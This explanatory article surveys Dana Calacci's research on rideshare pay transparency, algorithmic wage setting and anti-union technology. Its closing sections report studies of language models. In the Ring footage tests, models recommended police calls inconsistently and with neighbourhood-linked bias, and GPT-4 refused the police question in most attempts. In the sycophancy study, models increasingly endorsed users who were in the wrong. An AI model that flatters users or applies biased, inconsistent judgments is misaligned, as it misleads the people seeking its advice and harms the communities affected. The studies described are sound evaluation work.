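Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-75 on June 5, 2024. Since February 2025, it has required ride-hailing companies to show the driver and passenger, after each ride, what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips. Companies must also show drivers the destination and expected pay before they accept a trip. The law sets rules for closing drivers' accounts and requires companies to report data to the state twice a year. It does not set a minimum wage or cap the share of fares that companies keep (the "take rate", a term the law does not use), but drivers and passengers can now calculate that share from the disclosed amounts.

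Organisers gave FairFare some of the credit. They told the researchers that it "gave us a clearer picture of what to debate" and helped them demand transparency. Rides with take rates of 80% or more were especially useful because they backed up drivers' stories. These comments come from one 45-minute interview with two union officials. Calacci and colleagues warn of response bias, the tendency to say what an interviewer wants to hear. The officials were "largely uncritical" of FairFare and planned to keep working with the team. One team member was also a part-time organiser for the same union.

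The researchers' claims about their influence on the law vary in strength. Princeton CITP's *Building on Colorado's Success*, which the team wrote two weeks after the signing, credits the team's research and its partners with influencing the "actual bill language". The conclusion of the FairFare paper also claims a direct influence on the law's wording, but in the discussion section the researchers acknowledge that they cannot trace any particular phrase to their data. The evidence supports only this weaker claim. The union had sought a transparency law before FairFare existed, drivers testified about their own fares, and Uber took part in the negotiations. FairFare gave the organisers independent figures to use in those negotiations, and they say they felt better prepared.

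The average itself was less useful to the organisers. Calacci and colleagues write that when the data did not support the organisers' arguments, as with the 55% guess, the organisers looked for ways to produce data that did. This is a problem for research that starts from workers' questions, because the workers may already have an answer in mind.

Uber sued three weeks before the disclosure rules took effect. It argued that they violated its right to free speech by forcing it to tell customers, in effect, that it takes too much money. The state replied that Uber could add whatever context it liked. On January 31, 2025, Judge Daniel Domenico refused to suspend the rules, according to the Denver Gazette's *Federal judge rejects Uber's challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect*. His reasons were mostly procedural. Private parties could also sue to enforce the law, not just the officials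 Uber had sued, and Uber had taken part in the legislative process for over a year without raising the constitutional issue. He thought the rules might burden Uber's speech but left that question for a trial.

Uber and Colorado's labour department settled before trial in November 2025 on undisclosed terms, and Uber moved to drop the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). The law survived, but other states that copy it could face the same free speech argument.

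It is unclear whether the law has raised drivers' incomes. Drivers hoped that passengers would tip more once they saw the split, and Dalal said in Princeton CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare* that the team was using FairFare to find out. Uber claimed that tips had fallen. Mila Rostain, writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, notes that the company cited no data and had removed the option to tip during a ride, although the law did not require this.

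The new screens also show drivers only their own rides, one at a time, which is the kind of individual access that Calacci and Stein had found inadequate. In the June 2024 policy memo *Call for Transparency in Rideshare Platform Operations*, Rao, Dalal, Calacci and colleagues (2024) argued that companies should publish monthly data on every trip, along with information on how their algorithms assign work and set pay. They answered the objection that this would expose passengers by pointing out that Chicago already publishes trip data with identities removed. They also argued that companies could protect trade secrets by disclosing what goes into an algorithm and what comes out, without the code. Chicago officials told them that the city's system cost about $65,000 a year to run.

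By late November 2024, after a campaign by a progressive news organisation, more than 500 drivers across the country had contributed data on over 800,000 rides to FairFare. By December 2025, according to Schwarz, the total was four million rides from more than a thousand accounts. Drivers in Seattle also use FairFare to support claims for compensation, which the city entitles them to if a platform wrongly closes their account. They have to show what they earned each day for the previous 12 weeks, and FairFare can print that record.

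## Penn State since 2024: personalised pay, union busting and language models

In July 2024 Calacci became an assistant professor in human-centred AI at Penn State's College of Information Sciences and Technology. Her Penn State profile lists four research interests: data tools for workers, data rights as labour rights, commercial surveillance such as Ring's, and AI audits based on evidence from the public. A paper on FairFare, the tool for collecting Uber drivers' trip records, appeared in a journal in February 2026. She also worked on FareShare, which estimates the wages a driver has lost after a ride-hailing company closes their account. Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built it with the largest drivers' union in Washington State and found that it could cut the time needed for the calculation by more than 95%.

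### Personalised pay

The Shipt audit tested whether a new formula had cut workers' pay. In an April 2025 lecture, Calacci turned to the possibility that companies pay people different amounts for the same work based on what software infers about them.

A company that records which offers a driver accepts and refuses can estimate the lowest pay that driver will take. Suppose one driver would accept $9 for a trip and another would refuse anything below $12. To get both drivers at a single rate, the company has to pay each of them $12, or $24 in total. If it can set a rate for each driver, it pays $21. Veena Dubal, the law professor who doubts that data rights help drivers much, called this "algorithmic wage discrimination". Her article *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) draws on several years of fieldwork with on-demand workers who were organising.

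The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* (2025) describes a Lyft driver, Nicole, who drove on Saturdays until she had made $200 towards her mortgage. Within two months her Saturday earnings had dropped by as much as $50. They dropped by another $50 over the next year, and she started working Sundays too. Lyft's software might have learned that she would keep driving until she reached her target, even if it paid her less. Lyft might also have cut everyone's pay, or more drivers might have been competing for the same passengers. Telling these explanations apart would require pooled records from many drivers.

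Calacci presented preliminary results from a large dataset of this kind, built with drivers and organisers. According to Penn State's *How AI is Reshaping Your Paycheck*, platforms "appear to optimize workers' pay in real time" in ways that undermine equal pay for equal work. She expects such systems to make incomes less secure, weaken workers' collective power and spread beyond app work. The loss of collective power seems plausible, because workers paid individual rates have no common rate to bargain over. She proposes transparency, collective data rights and accountability for the algorithms.

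The best evidence on how algorithmic pay has affected drivers comes from Britain. Until 2023, Uber took a fixed share of each fare there, first 20% and later 25%. It then introduced "dynamic pricing", which varies the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately from trip to trip. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, using records that the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange had obtained through data subject access requests. Jake Stein had earlier written with Calacci on collective data rights, and the Shipt Calculator directly inspired parts of the audit.

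After the change, Uber's median share rose, and on some trips it took 50%. Drivers also spent more time waiting without pay. Their hourly income, adjusted for inflation and before operating costs, fell from over £22 to just over £19, according to the University of Oxford (2025). Most drivers earned less per hour, although a few earned more. Pay for past trips also became a poor predictor of pay for similar trips.

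None of this shows that Uber sets pay according to what it knows about the individual driver. Its formula includes the place, the time and the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, but Uber has not disclosed the other factors. The chance of a driver cancelling could depend on that driver's record, but demand and traffic could also explain much of the variation. Unequal earnings do not prove that a formula is personal either. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth cites research involving Uber's chief economist, which found that women drivers earned about 7% less than men even though neither the pay formula nor the assignment of rides depended on gender.

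Simultaneous offers to different drivers for the same ride would be better evidence. Trip histories can't show them, because only one driver completes each ride. The Center mentions a California experiment in which Uber and Lyft drivers found that the apps offered them different pay for the same work. That would show that pay differed, but not why.

In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange's international arm brought a collective action against Uber in an Amsterdam court on behalf of drivers in seven countries, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. The group alleges that Uber profiles drivers, sets their pay by solely automated decisions and unlawfully trained its algorithm on their past data. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber "categorically rejected the allegations".

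The evidence for personalised pay outside app work is much weaker. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth reviewed 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers and judged that the products of 20 were highly likely to produce it. Four of the 20 sold to healthcare employers and five to customer service, and 16 linked their products to payroll or personnel systems. But the reviewers inferred the risk from what the products could do and did not observe anyone's wages. For several products, they described employers' use as only likely or apparent. *Gig Companies Are Using Your Data* (Sheera, 2026) reports that the practice is spreading to other sectors, but relies on the same review. The AI Now Institute's *Life Under the Algorithm* illustrates the practice with a fictional worker based on several real experiences.

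Employers rarely buy a separate tool for setting wages. In the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), Wilneida Negrón writes that pay decisions are usually made in the settings of scheduling, timekeeping and payroll software, such as a rule that deducts time automatically or a score that decides who qualifies for a bonus. State proposals have focused on bans and on telling workers about the systems. Negrón also wants employers to record which data the software used, which rule it applied, what changed and who approved the change. Regulators could use these records to compare workers across a whole company, whereas FairFare can compare only drivers who volunteer.

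### How employers use technology against unions

Calacci's research on worker data had mostly concerned contractors, who in the US generally have no right to bargain collectively. She then studied employees who do have that right. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), by Reiber, Kim, Calacci and Allison McDonald, examined union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, where graduate workers went on strike in 2024.

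The researchers read 142 documents, including news reports, academic studies, workers' own accounts, leaked company files and case files from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections. Frederick Reiber went through them marking each instance in which technology had helped an employer resist a union. An early draft had five tactics, but the researchers dropped "stalling" because they found clear examples only at Amazon. They defined the other four as follows:

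- Surveillance is tracking workers or predicting their behaviour. Amazon ranked its Whole Foods stores by their risk of unionising, using data such as staff turnover, calls to human resources and recorded safety violations.
- Spacing is using technology, or rules about technology, to limit workers' chances to communicate. Boston University refused to give the union contact details for the workers it represented.
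- Screaming is flooding workers with anti-union messages. Amazon sent them through the app that warehouse staff need for work, sometimes in the middle of the night.
- Scabbing is using software to help replace union labour. When Amazon workers struck before Christmas in 2024, the company said it could move orders to other sites, and it reportedly found replacement drivers through its gig-work app, Amazon Flex.

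The tactics reinforce one another. For example, workers who can't talk to colleagues hear mainly from their employer, and cameras make it easier to keep workers apart. During a strike by graduate workers, Boston University paid them only if they confirmed through an online form each week that they had worked. An adviser might have pretended to forget to report a striking student, but the form gave the university a weekly count of strikers in each department, and the union had trouble collecting equally good figures.

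Strikers also found that the university controlled the website where they kept their teaching materials and grades. The university locked some of them out, and others removed their materials because they feared a replacement would use them. In a leaked email, administrators suggested that generative AI could give feedback on assignments during the strike. After protests, the university denied that it meant to replace anyone with AI, and the researchers found no evidence that it had done so.

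The evidence is uneven. The labour board found that Starbucks had closed 23 stores to counter the union, which Starbucks denies. But the claim that software made it easier for Starbucks to replace or move union supporters rests largely on the company's use of digital hiring and scheduling. Reiber and colleagues chose campaigns in which reporters had already described technology as important, so the study can't show how common the tactics are. They also did not consider employers' statements, on the grounds that these often contradict workers' accounts. This is questionable because readers most need both accounts when they conflict. The paper discloses that Reiber had helped organise the Boston campaign.

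The study does not measure how much the tactics affect whether workers unionise. Workers at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, rejected a union by 1,798 votes to 738 in 2021, in an election whose status is still contested. But workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted for one in 2022, and the Starbucks union represents workers at about 550 stores.

The Whole Foods ranking supports the case for collective data rights that Calacci and Stein made in 2023. If software marks a store as risky because of its turnover and safety record, a worker there can't escape the consequences by keeping her own data private. Reiber and colleagues therefore favour a legal ban on electronic monitoring of workers.

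They are much less hopeful about tools. They write that approaches such as digital workerism, which Calacci had used at Shipt, are effective for research and advocacy but "remain structurally outside workplace and shop floor conflicts". In their view, employers can take over most tools that do not change who holds power. They suggest designing for resistance instead, such as an app that warns gig workers when a job would replace a striker, or anonymous messaging to coordinate a "work-to-rule", in which employees slow production by following every rule exactly.

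### Testing AI systems with real records

Calacci argues that experts who test AI in a lab can't foresee all the risks of systems already in use, and that researchers should therefore collect evidence with the communities those systems affect. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue that machine-learning researchers often win money and influence by promising that a new method will benefit society, but nobody is held accountable when the benefits fail to appear.

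Her two studies of large language models, both with Shomik Jain and Ashia Wilson of MIT, tested the models on records from people's lives rather than invented cases. The first, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), asked models to judge footage from Amazon Ring cameras. It used 928 videos from the roughly 519,000 Calacci had collected for her study of Ring's Neighbors network. Each was from 2019 and showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. Paid annotators classed 39% of the videos as thefts or break-ins and the rest as ordinary events, such as a visitor waiting at the door.

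The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video. In separate prompts, they asked whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, while GPT-4 did so 0.5% of the time and Claude about 12%. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police about 45% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 20% of the time. For videos with no crime, the rates were 39% for Gemini, 12% for GPT-4 and 43% for Claude.

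Jain and colleagues call this "norm inconsistency", meaning that a model applies different norms in similar situations. The two answers do not always contradict each other, though. Gemini gave an ambiguous answer to the crime question 90% of the time, and someone who is unsure whether a crime is happening might reasonably call the police. Claude's failure to tell the videos apart is more damaging, since it recommended calling the police for about 47% of the videos that showed a crime, a rate barely higher than for those that did not.

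Although the models received no information about the neighbourhoods, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police where more residents were white. The researchers controlled for the activity, the time of day, the person's skin tone and gender, and other features of the area. This evidence of bias is suggestive but not strong. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question in 81% of attempts, so its result is based on 257 videos. Without those controls, Gemini recommended calling the police for crimes more often in majority-white areas (65%) than elsewhere (52%).

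The researchers did not find that models recommended calling the police more often for people with darker skin. They suspect that developers had already worked on that bias because it was well known, and they warn that tests for expected biases can miss others. The study did not compare the models' decisions with people's, and the models it tested are long out of date. Amazon had said it was exploring generative AI for its home-security products, but Ring was not using these models to decide when to call the police.

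### Sycophancy after two weeks of conversation

The second study was about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with users or mirror their views. Researchers usually test for it with a single question and no information about the user, whereas a commercial chatbot may have weeks of conversation to draw on. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 US college students to use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, on subjects from coursework to personal finance.

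The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten situations adapted from a Reddit forum. In every case, Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and on a sample of them it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

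The researchers tested each model under three conditions: without any context, with a student's conversations, and with a "memory profile", a summary of the student drawn from those conversations. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
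| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |

(Strictly, the changes are estimates for students who were neither men nor liberals, but the study found no significant differences between groups.)

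The memory profile had the largest effect on three of the models, but it came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have mattered more than any information about the student. When the researchers substituted unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. A long conversation may therefore make some models more agreeable whatever it is about. The Llama figures are the least certain, because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' conversations for which the model produced gibberish.

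To test whether models mirrored political views, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explain policies on subjects such as abortion and taxes, with and without a student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average, but the match was a quarter to half a point closer when the model could accurately infer the student's politics than when it inferred nothing. Students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guess about their politics as at least somewhat accurate 71% of the time, and Claude's 45%.

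The study included only 38 students and could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, which may work differently. The students supplied the conversations and judged the political answers, but the researchers chose the questions, so the test was crowdsourced but, unlike the Shipt audit, not co-designed. Jain and colleagues suggest that future studies have people try the test questions in their own chat windows, where the chatbot already has their history.
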